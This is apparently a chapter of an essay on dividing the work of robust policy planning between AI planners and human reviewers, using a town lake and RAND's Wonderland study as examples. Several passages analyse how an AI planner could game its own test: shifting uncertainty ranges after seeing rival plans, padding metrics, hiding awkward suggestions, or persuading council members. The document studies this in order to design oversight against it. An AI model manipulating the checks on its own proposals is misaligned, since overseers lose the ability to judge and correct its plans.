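The analysis began with one lever, a pollution tax that would speed up "decoupling", the rate at which innovation reduces pollution per unit of output. It tested 16 plans, which raised that rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North and in the South. Slight Speed-Up, which added 1 point in both regions, had only mild regret in almost every future mapped when judged by output and longevity in the North. On the world measure that included the environment, its regret was overwhelming wherever the economy grew faster than the decoupling rate.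 Crash Effort, which added 2 points in the North and 4 in the South, did well in those futures but imposed needless costs where the problem would largely have gone away without it. Each of the 16 plans failed badly across a wide range of futures on at least one measure.

So the researchers invented milestones, which limit how far economic growth may outpace decoupling and require governments to adjust their policies each year to stay within the limit. The strictest version, No Increase, allowed no gap in either region after 2010. It looked robust until a computer search found its worst future, in which speeding up decoupling in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. In that future, the environment could tolerate far more pollution than today's, and the Southern economy was set to grow by 7.5 percent a year. Enforcing the milestone made that economy collapse. No Increase scored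 −7 percent on the world measure that includes the environment, while a plan with a milestone only in the North scored 6 percent. No Increase therefore had a regret of 13 points.

The researchers then let governments relax the milestones. The new plan, Safety Valve, kept the same goal but limited spending on it to 1 percent of output in each region, which prevented ruinous costs. In Safety Valve's worst future, decoupling was again expensive, so the plan allowed pollution to grow, and epidemics devastated a population that was extremely sensitive to environmental damage. The plan scored −10 percent in that future, and even the best alternative scored −2 percent.

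| Added during the study | Elements changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | L and R | No fixed increase in decoupling was robust |
| Permission to relax the milestones | L and R | Meeting them could cost too much |
| A technological leap, a global epidemic and a change in human values | X and R | RAND experts were trying to break Safety Valve |

Each new kind of plan also changed which uncertainties mattered. The success of the milestone plans depended mostly on economic growth, decoupling and the cost of policy. Safety Valve's success depended more on how fragile the environment was and on the values and abilities of future decision makers. A reviewer who had spent a fixed budget narrowing the economic ranges, because they mattered most for the milestone plans, would have studied the wrong uncertainties for Safety Valve.

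The experts' suggestions show that a late addition can matter even when its effect looks small. Before they spoke, Safety Valve had high regret in 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that a decision maker should prefer it unless each of those futures was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. With odds of exactly ten, the total probability of a bad future would be

$$\frac{51\times10}{2227+51\times10}\approx0.19$$

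After the researchers added the technological leap, 61 of 2,264 futures had high regret and the odds fell to five, equivalent to a total probability of about 12 percent. They concluded that the surprises did not seriously challenge Safety Valve. But someone who put the chance of a bad future at 15 percent would choose Safety Valve before the leap was added and reject it afterward.

The study supports part of the objection. New levers required new code and drew attention to different uncertainties, but the researchers used the same four measures throughout. The search that found No Increase's failure also varied quantities already in the model, such as the cost of policy, so a fixed but wide set of ranges might have caught it. But milestones were a new rule for setting an existing lever, so these findings may not apply to a lever that adds a new physical process, such as dosing a lake.

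The clearest case of a missing metric came from a gap in the model (R) that the researchers could not fix. Wonderland did not represent education, so they could not test spending on schools as a lever (L) or count education as a measure of progress (M). They acknowledge that anyone who considers education crucial could easily challenge their analysis.

### Freezing or reopening the lists

If the council keeps its lists frozen, it will score the dosing plan without counting the plan's harms. But if it reopens the lists each time a planner proposes something, the planner gains influence over how its own proposals are scored.

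Freezing the metrics also favours new levers that cause unmeasured harm. Suppose one plan provides 10 units of measured benefit and does no harm, while a second provides 14 units and does 8 units of harm that no metric covers. The second has a net benefit of only 6, but it scores higher on the frozen metrics. A planner that searches through enough unusual levers will tend to find such plans, because unmeasured harm doesn't lower their scores.

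Suppose the council reopens its lists and asks the planner how long the binding lasts. The planner, whose plan doses the lake every 15 years, answers that the average is 15 years and can cite good evidence. *Longevity and effectiveness of aluminum addition to reduce sediment phosphorus release* reports an average of 11 years, which rises to 15 with estimates for lakes that were still in better condition when measurements ended. *The efficiency of phosphate inactivation in the bottom sediments* adds examples of lakes that still benefited from aluminium after 15 to 20 years. If the council then sets the range at 15 to 20 years, the plan passes at every value in that range. But if the binding lasts 11 years in this lake, phosphorus exceeds 0.54 in year 14, a year before the second dose.

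The range of binding durations also affects how plans compare under a regret rule. A plan that releases 0.026 a year and uses no chemical scores the same however long the binding lasts, but it has a regret of 0.054 a year on income next to a dosing plan that releases 0.08. If the range includes short durations, the dosing plan also has regret, measured in lost clean years. Without short durations, the council sees only the income that the cautious plan gives up. A planner might also propose a lever it expects the council to reject, to get a metric or future added that counts against a rival plan. Like plan C earlier, a rejected proposal can change which of the other plans wins.

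Freezing seems to cause the more dangerous of the two errors. An opponent can still dispute a range that a planner has influenced, because it is written down, but has nothing to dispute when the list has no entry for fish.

### Restricting planners to known levers

The simplest response is to limit planners to levers for which the council already has metrics, ranges and code. Planners can then search as extensively as needed without introducing anything that the test doesn't cover.

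This would not necessarily rule out the chemical. Lake managers have used phosphorus binders for several decades, so a council with competent advisers could have put dosing on its list at the start, along with a range of 0 to 45 years for the binding. Much of the trouble in the example arose because the council had thought only about releases. But laboratories are still developing many of the newest materials, and according to *The efficiency of phosphate inactivation in the bottom sediments*, most may never come into large-scale use, partly because of their cost. If a planner proposed one of these, the council would have to write a range with almost no record to draw on.

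A familiar lever can behave unexpectedly in a new place. In some of the 114 lakes, the predicted life of the aluminium treatment was very different from the measured life. Stockholm University reports that all the lakes with this mismatch had moderate or large numbers of bottom-feeding fish, which dig in the sediment and stir up phosphorus. A council could copy another town's code for aluminium dosing exactly and still get the wrong answer because its own lake has many of these fish.

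Restricting the planner to known levers also removes most of the benefit of having an inventive one. If Lempert and colleagues had kept to the pollution tax, they would have finished with 16 plans, none of them robust. A council loses little from the restriction if its known levers already include a good plan, but a great deal if they offer only bad ones. In that case, it can't tell from the list alone whether a better lever exists.

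### Asking the planner what its proposal adds

The council could instead accept new levers only if each proposal lists the uncertainties, effects and equations the lever adds. The planner for the lake would have to state that binding wears off, that doses cost money and that aluminium can affect aquatic life. A language model could probably write a decent first draft of this list in minutes, since all three points appear in published guidance.

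The planner's list is still weak evidence that nothing is missing, because even an honest planner leaves out what it hasn't thought of, such as bottom-feeding fish. The council should treat the list as a minimum. It can accept the planner's warning that binding may wear off without accepting the planner's estimate of when that would happen.

Every new line of code contains assumptions, and the council can check them with little effort by asking for the range and source of each one. The line that halves recycling, for instance, assumes a strength of one half, an unlimited duration and a cost of zero. Asking about those three values would have revealed the two missing uncertainties, but not the harm to wildlife, because the code has no number for wildlife.

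### An independent search for omissions

Somebody outside the planning has to look for effects that are absent from the code. For the lake, the obvious people are an ecologist, a water chemist and someone who fishes there. They would not all have to understand the model. For example, if an angler says the lake is full of carp, that fact changes the range for the binding.

In the RAND study, experts conducted a search of this kind by trying to break Safety Valve, with modest results. The researchers used only surprises they could represent with fairly simple code changes. The researchers believe the experts would have succeeded with a better process, more time or a greater willingness to change the model. An independent party therefore needs the power to have the code changed. Otherwise it can report only the omissions that the existing model can represent.

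Independent review has the same limits here as it does for uncertainty ranges. A second AI system that read the same studies may overlook the same fish, and no panel of people can certify that a list is complete.

The plan can cover part of the remaining gap by including monitoring and a response. ITRC advises monitoring phosphorus after an aluminium treatment to detect when the binding is saturated. Suppose the town does so and the binding stops after 11 years. In year 12 the phosphorus level is 0.41. If the town stops all releases immediately, the lake slowly clears. If it waits another year, the level reaches 0.49 and keeps rising even without releases, because with a natural inflow of 0.02 the point of no return is about 0.45. Monitoring can make up for a poor estimate of how long the binding lasts, but in this example only if the town reacts within a year.

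Monitoring works only for what somebody has decided to measure. A phosphorus gauge would alert the council if a dose wore off early, but not if fish were dying. The council could still start with a small dose in one bay and ask the ecologist to report anything unusual. This takes time and would miss effects that appear only after decades, such as a build-up in the sediment.

None of these replies removes the dilemma. When a new lever is proposed, it is probably best for the planner to disclose what it knows, an independent party to search for the rest, and the reviewers to decide what enters the lists. This keeps the planner from controlling its own test, but it means giving up the idea that reviewers can finish the test first. A loose rule for making such changes would bring back the problem the freeze was meant to solve.

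### When the original division holds

The division works as proposed when the problem is closed. In a closed problem, the planner can act only through quantities that the code already represents, and it can set them only at levels for which the code and the ranges are credible. The metrics or the limits on plans also cover every effect of those actions that people care about.

Operating an existing reservoir comes close. The levers are the volumes of water released through known gates at known times, engineers have long records of inflows, and the people affected by floods, irrigation and electricity have had years to learn what bothers them. A planner can search millions of schedules without adding a new uncertainty. Reviewers could still write a bad formula, as the Red River studies showed, but they can discover this in trial runs before the freeze.

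The council can also close a release schedule for the lake by setting an upper limit on each year's release. Without a limit, a planner could propose releasing 1.04 in the final year, and the town's scientists have no measurements to support the code at that level.

Sustainable development is an open problem. The possible levers include taxes, schools and institutions that nobody has designed yet, and each affects different people in different ways. A town that asks "What should we do about our lake?" has a much smaller open problem. Freezing the metrics and ranges for such problems means guessing what every future proposal might affect.

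The council can often tell which kind of problem it has by trying to run a new plan in the existing code. If the plan needs a new equation, the council has to reopen the lists, because the equation will contain quantities without ranges and may describe effects without metrics. A plan that runs in the existing code may still need a new metric. For example, the code could run a plan to stop all releases every second year, but that plan would also close the town's farms and factories in those years. If the council has no metric for jobs, the results will not show this.

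Many real problems need both fixed and open lists. The council could freeze its lists for release schedules and let a planner search the schedules at full speed, while the dosing plan goes through a slower review in which the lists can still change. When that review ends, the council should run the release schedules again with the revised lists. Two schedules that had looked equally good may differ on the metric for harm to fish, which was added because of the aluminium.

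## Other ways to divide the work

If the lists can still change during a review, the review needs rules about who may change them. A town could share out those powers instead of giving whole elements to planners or reviewers. Four designs for doing this make it easier to choose between freezing and reopening the lists, but each gives someone a new way to influence the result.

### Interactive search

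In most of the searches described so far, the computer finishes before people see any plans. Shavazipour, Kwakkel and Miettinen (2021), in *Multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization under deep uncertainty*, developed a method of this kind and tested it on the lake problem. They later designed a method that lets people steer the search while it runs. In *Let decision-makers direct the search for robust solutions* (2025), they argue that the older methods have mostly stayed in academic case studies because people struggle to track trade-offs across many futures and have little confidence in plans they didn't help generate.

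The new method has two phases. In the scoping phase, people define the levers, metrics, limits, uncertainties and robustness rule. The computer then generates futures, calculates the best possible value of each metric in each future, and identifies the futures in which plans would do badly.

In the interactive phase, the decision maker picks a few futures and sets a target for each metric in each one. The computer uses these targets to find a handful of plans. She shortlists the ones she likes and checks how they perform across all the futures, then stops or revises her targets for another round.

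The researchers' conference slides, *Interactive multi-scenario multi-objective robust optimization for decision-making under deep uncertainty* (2025), give an example in which a fishery and a city both pollute a river. The two levers are the share of pollution that each removes. The four metrics are water quality at the fishery, water quality at the city, the fishery's investment return and the rise in the city's tax rate. A plan passes if dissolved oxygen exceeds 4 milligrams per litre in both places, the return exceeds 4 percent and the tax rise stays below 0.1 percent.

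The computer generated 10,000 futures, and the decision maker used six of them to guide the search. Each round therefore needed 24 targets, and the computer returned four plans. After three rounds the shortlist had seven plans. The analyst tested them in all 10,000 futures, counting how often each plan met each threshold. The outcome was a comparison of the plans' strengths, with no single winner.

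The targets changed a great deal between rounds, but the pass marks stayed the same. In the second round, the decision maker asked for a water quality of 15 at the city in every future, although the best possible value in any of the six futures was 4.61. An impossible target like this can still direct the computer's search towards the preferred metric. A council could also revise its targets while keeping its pass marks fixed, since a new target only changes which plans the computer finds, while a lower pass mark could let through a favourite plan that would otherwise fail.

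The scoping phase also showed that some demands could not be met. In three of the six futures, no plan could reach 4 milligrams of oxygen per litre in both places. In the worst of the 10,000 futures, the highest achievable oxygen level at the fishery was about −1 milligram per litre, which is physically impossible. Steering the search doesn't fix the ranges or equations that produce such results, so somebody still has to check those ranges and equations.

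The example gives no evidence that the method helps real officials. The slides don't identify who played the decision maker, and in their conference abstract Shavazipour and colleagues call the river problem hypothetical and the demonstration a proof of concept. They say the method needs experiments on real problems and leave open how a group would use it. The general idea is older, since Zhou-Kangas, Miettinen and Sindhya had already built a decision maker's preferences into a search for robust solutions in *Interactive Multiobjective Robust Optimization with NIMBUS* (2018).

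### AI-assisted elicitation

An AI system could instead help reviewers write the metrics. It would ask them about their goals, draft a list from their answers and show them unusual situations that the list doesn't handle well. The reviewers would then amend and approve the list. ARIA's programme includes plans for such tools, and Ammann wants them to work even when the relevant knowledge is spread across several people.

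People could use help choosing criteria. According to *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (2025), the criteria people first propose tend to have only a doubtful connection to what they care about, and time pressure turns early drafts into official policy.

*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that arranges a seminar series. When no existing rule covers a situation, such as a speaker asking to present by video, the assistant asks its user what to do and stores the answer as a new rule. An AI system could similarly ask the lakeside council whether a year counts as clean if phosphorus stays below 0.54 but algae close the beach in August. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a related idea to a robot that carries coffee. The questions focus on what the stated goal leaves unspecified, and some include an explanation that names the missing feature.

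An AI system that drafts the list without asking anyone is likely to miss things. In the case studies in *CritLens* (2026), a language model's first set of criteria had a coverage rate below 60 percent. In Simon and Siebert's tests, GPT-4o Mini's objectives were most complete for energy decisions in the US Department of Defense, where the experts had taken their own objectives from public documents that were probably in the model's training data. A town's hopes for its lake are less likely to be in such documents. INFORMS's *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality* reports that the model produced smaller and better organised sets when the researchers combined expert criticism with step-by-step prompting.

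Even a long interview may convey little about how someone would decide. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, and another model tried to predict their answers.

| Information used for the prediction | Accuracy |
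|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Ten main interview answers | 39.5% |
| Full interview, with follow-up questions | 40.0% |
| The other participants' most common answer | 40.7% |

So the interviews made no reliable difference. For 85 percent of the wrong predictions that Su and colleagues audited, nothing in the transcript distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. But the interviews covered general psychological topics, whereas a council could ask its members directly about the lake. Still, an AI system that has interviewed the members shouldn't approve metrics on their behalf.

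People may trust such a system more than they should. In *AI and My Values* (2026), the values that a language model inferred from casual chats correlated at about 0.58 with people's answers to a standard survey. In a blind comparison, 75 percent of participants preferred the survey's profile of their values to the model's. Yet 13 of the 20 participants in *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) left convinced that AI can understand human values.

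### The questioner's influence

The main objection to AI-assisted elicitation is that the AI's questions can change people's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested this with 200 American adults who gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models not to recommend an action or promote any values. A control group instead read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

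People who had talked with a model gave more priority to personal interests and less to social ones than the control group did. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and had almost disappeared by the next task. People's opinions of the model didn't predict how much their values shifted, so the questions could still have influenced a council member who found them fair.

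An AI system that is trying to influence people can do much more. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that measured how far a conversation moved their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale. AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a human. If five of nine council members opposed a looser metric and switched at the 48 percent rate, two or three would change sides, enough to reverse the vote.

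The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims, and found those claims about as persuasive as true ones.

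These AI systems had instructions to persuade, so the results probably overstate an ordinary interviewer's influence. The results are more relevant if the interviewer has a stake in the metrics, which is a good reason not to let the planner ask the questions.

The council can also reduce the influence by approving a short list of written questions and putting the same ones to everybody. This may sacrifice little accuracy, since Su and colleagues got no better predictions from adaptive follow-up questions than from fixed ones (40.2 against 39.4 percent). Members can also confirm their metrics on another day without the AI system. That should help with the brief shift that Rahman and colleagues found, but perhaps not with deliberate persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues still detected an effect of 1.9 points after five to ten months, down from 12.9. Using several companies' models is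 no substitute for these precautions, because all three models tested shifted people in the same direction.

### A one-way rule

AI systems could also be allowed to make the test harder but never easier. They could add metrics and widen uncertainty ranges at any time, but only people could remove a metric or narrow a range. This is a hypothetical design, constructed here for comparison. *DoubleAgents* similarly has a set of rules that grows as the assistant finds cases the rules don't cover, but the user decides each case.

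The one-way rule stops a planner from narrowing a range to save its own plan. An AI system could also add how long the phosphorus binding lasts as soon as someone proposes dosing the lake, without waiting for a meeting.

But a planner can make a rival plan fail by making the test harder. Suppose the council's range for the removal rate starts at 0.38 and the natural inflow is 0.02. A resident proposes releasing 0.017 a year, and the planner proposes 0.010. Both plans pass, and the resident's earns 70 percent more. The planner then extends the range down to 0.35, where the town can safely release only about 0.012, so only the planner's plan passes. Any new lower limit from 0.345 to 0.375 would have the same effect.

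The planner may be right that 0.35 is possible, but it can choose where the range stops after seeing both plans. It could also extend the range to 0.25, where every release plan fails and the council is left with its fallback.

Adding metrics isn't harmless either. Suppose the council averages each plan's scores for income and cleanliness.

| | Income | Cleanliness | Average | Average after adding two copies of income |
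|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-release plan | 90 | 50 | 70 | 80 |
| Low-release plan | 60 | 90 | 75 | 67.5 |

The low-release plan wins at first. If the planner adds "farm jobs" and "farm tax revenue" as measures, and both follow income exactly, the high-release plan wins because income now effectively has three-quarters of the weight instead of half, even though the planner hasn't removed anything.

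The rule also doesn't work for the model, because an addition to the code can make the test easier to pass. For example, a new equation in which water plants absorb phosphorus would raise the amount that can safely be released.

The council could repair the rule by treating every AI addition as provisional. The computer would report results with and without each addition, which would affect the verdict only after people approved it. In the example, the council would learn that the resident's plan fails below a removal rate of about 0.377 and the planner's below about 0.341. It could then ask its scientists how likely the true rate is to fall between the two. This version is safer but takes more of the reviewers' time.

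### Separate planners and challengers

The town could also use one AI system to propose plans and another to look for futures in which those plans fail. People would rule on the disputes. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes related designs in which AI agents represent different viewpoints and criticise each other's positions over several rounds. RAND's experts did the second system's job when they tried to find futures in which Safety Valve would fail.

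The challenger has to see the plans, unlike an AI system that sets the initial ranges. It should spend the same effort on each plan, because a plan that faces 1,000 searches will probably look weaker than one that faces ten. If people accept a new future, the computer should test every plan in it.

Many disputes don't need to reach the council. Suppose the challenger objects that carp will shorten the life of the dosing treatment. The computer can calculate whether the plan fails if the binding lasts 11 years, and lake scientists can judge whether carp might have that effect. The council only has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

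*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) proposes a similar sequence for railway signalling data. A language model suggests a change, software checks it against formal rules and an engineer confirms it. A log records each suggestion with the result of its check. The software can't catch an error that no rule covers, just as the lake model can't show effects on fish if it doesn't include them.

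The design assumes that the challenger can see what the planner overlooks. Suppose 30 percent of flaws lie in a blind spot that the two systems share, and the challenger finds 80 percent of the others. The share of flaws it misses is

$$0.30+0.70\times0.20=0.44$$

A second challenger with the same blind spot reduces the miss rate to about 33 percent, even if it searches independently everywhere else. Adding more challengers with that blind spot can never bring the rate below 30 percent. Without a shared blind spot, one challenger would miss 20 percent and two would miss 4 percent.

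Choosing a challenger from another developer removes one source of bias. Su and colleagues chose their main auditor from a different model family than their predictor because AI judges tend to favour their own family's outputs. A challenger from another developer may still share the planner's gaps in knowledge, so people such as anglers and ecologists should also be able to submit challenges. The two AI systems should have no stake in each other's success and no private way to communicate.

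Persuasion is a problem here too, since both systems would be arguing before the council. If making more claims wins arguments regardless of accuracy, the council should limit the length of each side's case and have someone check the claims before it rules.

### Who holds each power

The table shows one way to assign the powers in each design. "Scientists" are the people who write and maintain the model, and "reviewers" are the council. The row for metrics in interactive search follows Shavazipour and colleagues' example, but a town could choose differently for several of the other entries. For instance, an AI interviewer could draft the model from residents' descriptions, as in Pei and colleagues' workflow.

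| Design | Element | Drafts | Amends | Approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive search | X | Scientists | Scientists | Reviewers |
| | L | Planner | Planner, after reviewers revise their targets | Reviewers |
| | R | Scientists | Scientists | Reviewers |
| | M | Reviewers | Reviewers change targets but keep pass marks | Reviewers |
| AI-assisted elicitation | X | AI interviewer | Reviewers and scientists | Reviewers |
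| | L | Planner | Planner | Reviewers |
| | R | AI interviewer | Scientists | Reviewers |
| | M | AI interviewer | Reviewers | Reviewers |
| One-way rule, before the repair | X | Reviewers | AI systems widen; reviewers widen or narrow | Nobody for AI additions; reviewers for the rest |
| | L | Planner | Planner | Reviewers |
| | R | Scientists | Scientists | Reviewers |
| | M | Reviewers | AI systems add; reviewers add or remove | Nobody for AI additions; reviewers for the rest |
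| Planner and challenger | X | Reviewers; challenger suggests futures | Reviewers | Reviewers |
| | L | Planner | Planner, in response to challenges | Reviewers |
| | R | Scientists | Scientists, in response to challenges | Reviewers |
| | M | Reviewers; challenger suggests metrics | Reviewers | Reviewers |

The designs have nearly the same levers and differ mainly in how AI systems can affect the metrics and uncertainties, and in whether their changes take effect before people approve them.

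### Limits on review time

Approval means little if reviewers don't have time to think about what they approve. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) treats policymakers' attention as a scarce resource. It also recommends making a specific person answerable for every decision to which a language model contributes, but a council member can hardly answer for a hundred changes approved in one evening.

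How many changes people can review carefully depends on the people and the changes. For example, if the council meets for three hours a month and spends 20 minutes on each change, it can rule on nine a month. A language model could suggest 100 metrics in a few minutes, and the council would need about 11 months to consider them.

Interactive search also takes a lot of work. The river example required 72 targets and 12 plans over three rounds, even though the problem had only two levers. The time for elicitation is easier to plan because an hour with each of nine members takes nine hours, plus the time to combine their lists. The one-way rule and the challenger have no natural limit, so the council would have to set a quota.

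A quota should favour suggestions that affect which plan wins. The computer can rerun the ranking with each suggestion and set aside those that don't change the winner, although two suggestions that make no difference separately may change it together. The AI planner shouldn't do this sorting, since it could hide an awkward suggestion. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the suggestions set aside. If 10 of 200 were important and reviewers checked 20 at random, they would have about a two in three chance of finding at least one.

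### When reviewers disagree

Getting the reviewers' approval is harder when the farmers and anglers on the council want different metrics. Averaging their targets in an interactive search could produce a plan that nobody wants. For example, if the farmers want a treatment plant and high releases, and the anglers want no plant and low releases, the average could call for half a plant, which would do the town little good.

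It is more useful to keep each group's metrics and score every plan on both sets. Workman et al. favour methods that can accommodate several sets of values in this way. For example, the council might have six farmers and three anglers, who score each of three plans out of ten.

| Plan | Farmers' score | Anglers' score |
|---|---|---|
| High release | 9 | 2 |
| Low release | 3 | 9 |
| Moderate release with reeds | 7 | 7 |

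If each member votes for their favourite, the high-release plan wins six votes to three. The separate scores reveal a compromise that both groups like fairly well, and they show the majority how much the others would lose under its first choice. They don't prove that the compromise is the right choice, since a farmer's 7 and an angler's 7 may not mean the same thing.

Under the one-way rule, only people can remove a metric, but the rule doesn't set how many of them must agree. If a simple majority is enough, the farmers can delete "fish caught", and the anglers' losses will disappear from the results. A safer rule would let any two or three members keep a metric on the list, so that it appears in every comparison. Those members wouldn't gain a veto, because the council would still choose the plan by its usual vote. Small groups could fill the list with duplicates, so each group might be limited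 to a fixed number of metrics.

AI systems can help people find the source of a disagreement. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes software for experts in law, ethics and psychology who write rules for machines such as healthcare robots. The software presents a situation in which two rules conflict, and a language model suggests ways to resolve the conflict. For the lake, one rule might stop all releases as soon as phosphorus gets too high, while another requires that farms get a month's notice before any closure. A simulated wet spring would show the council that it can't always follow both rules.

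In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an AI facilitator got groups to share more information, but their decisions did not improve. Farmers and anglers can agree on every fact about the lake and still disagree about how much income to give up for a year with a clean lake, so the council needs a voting rule as well as a facilitator. The council should choose that rule before anyone knows which plan it would favour.
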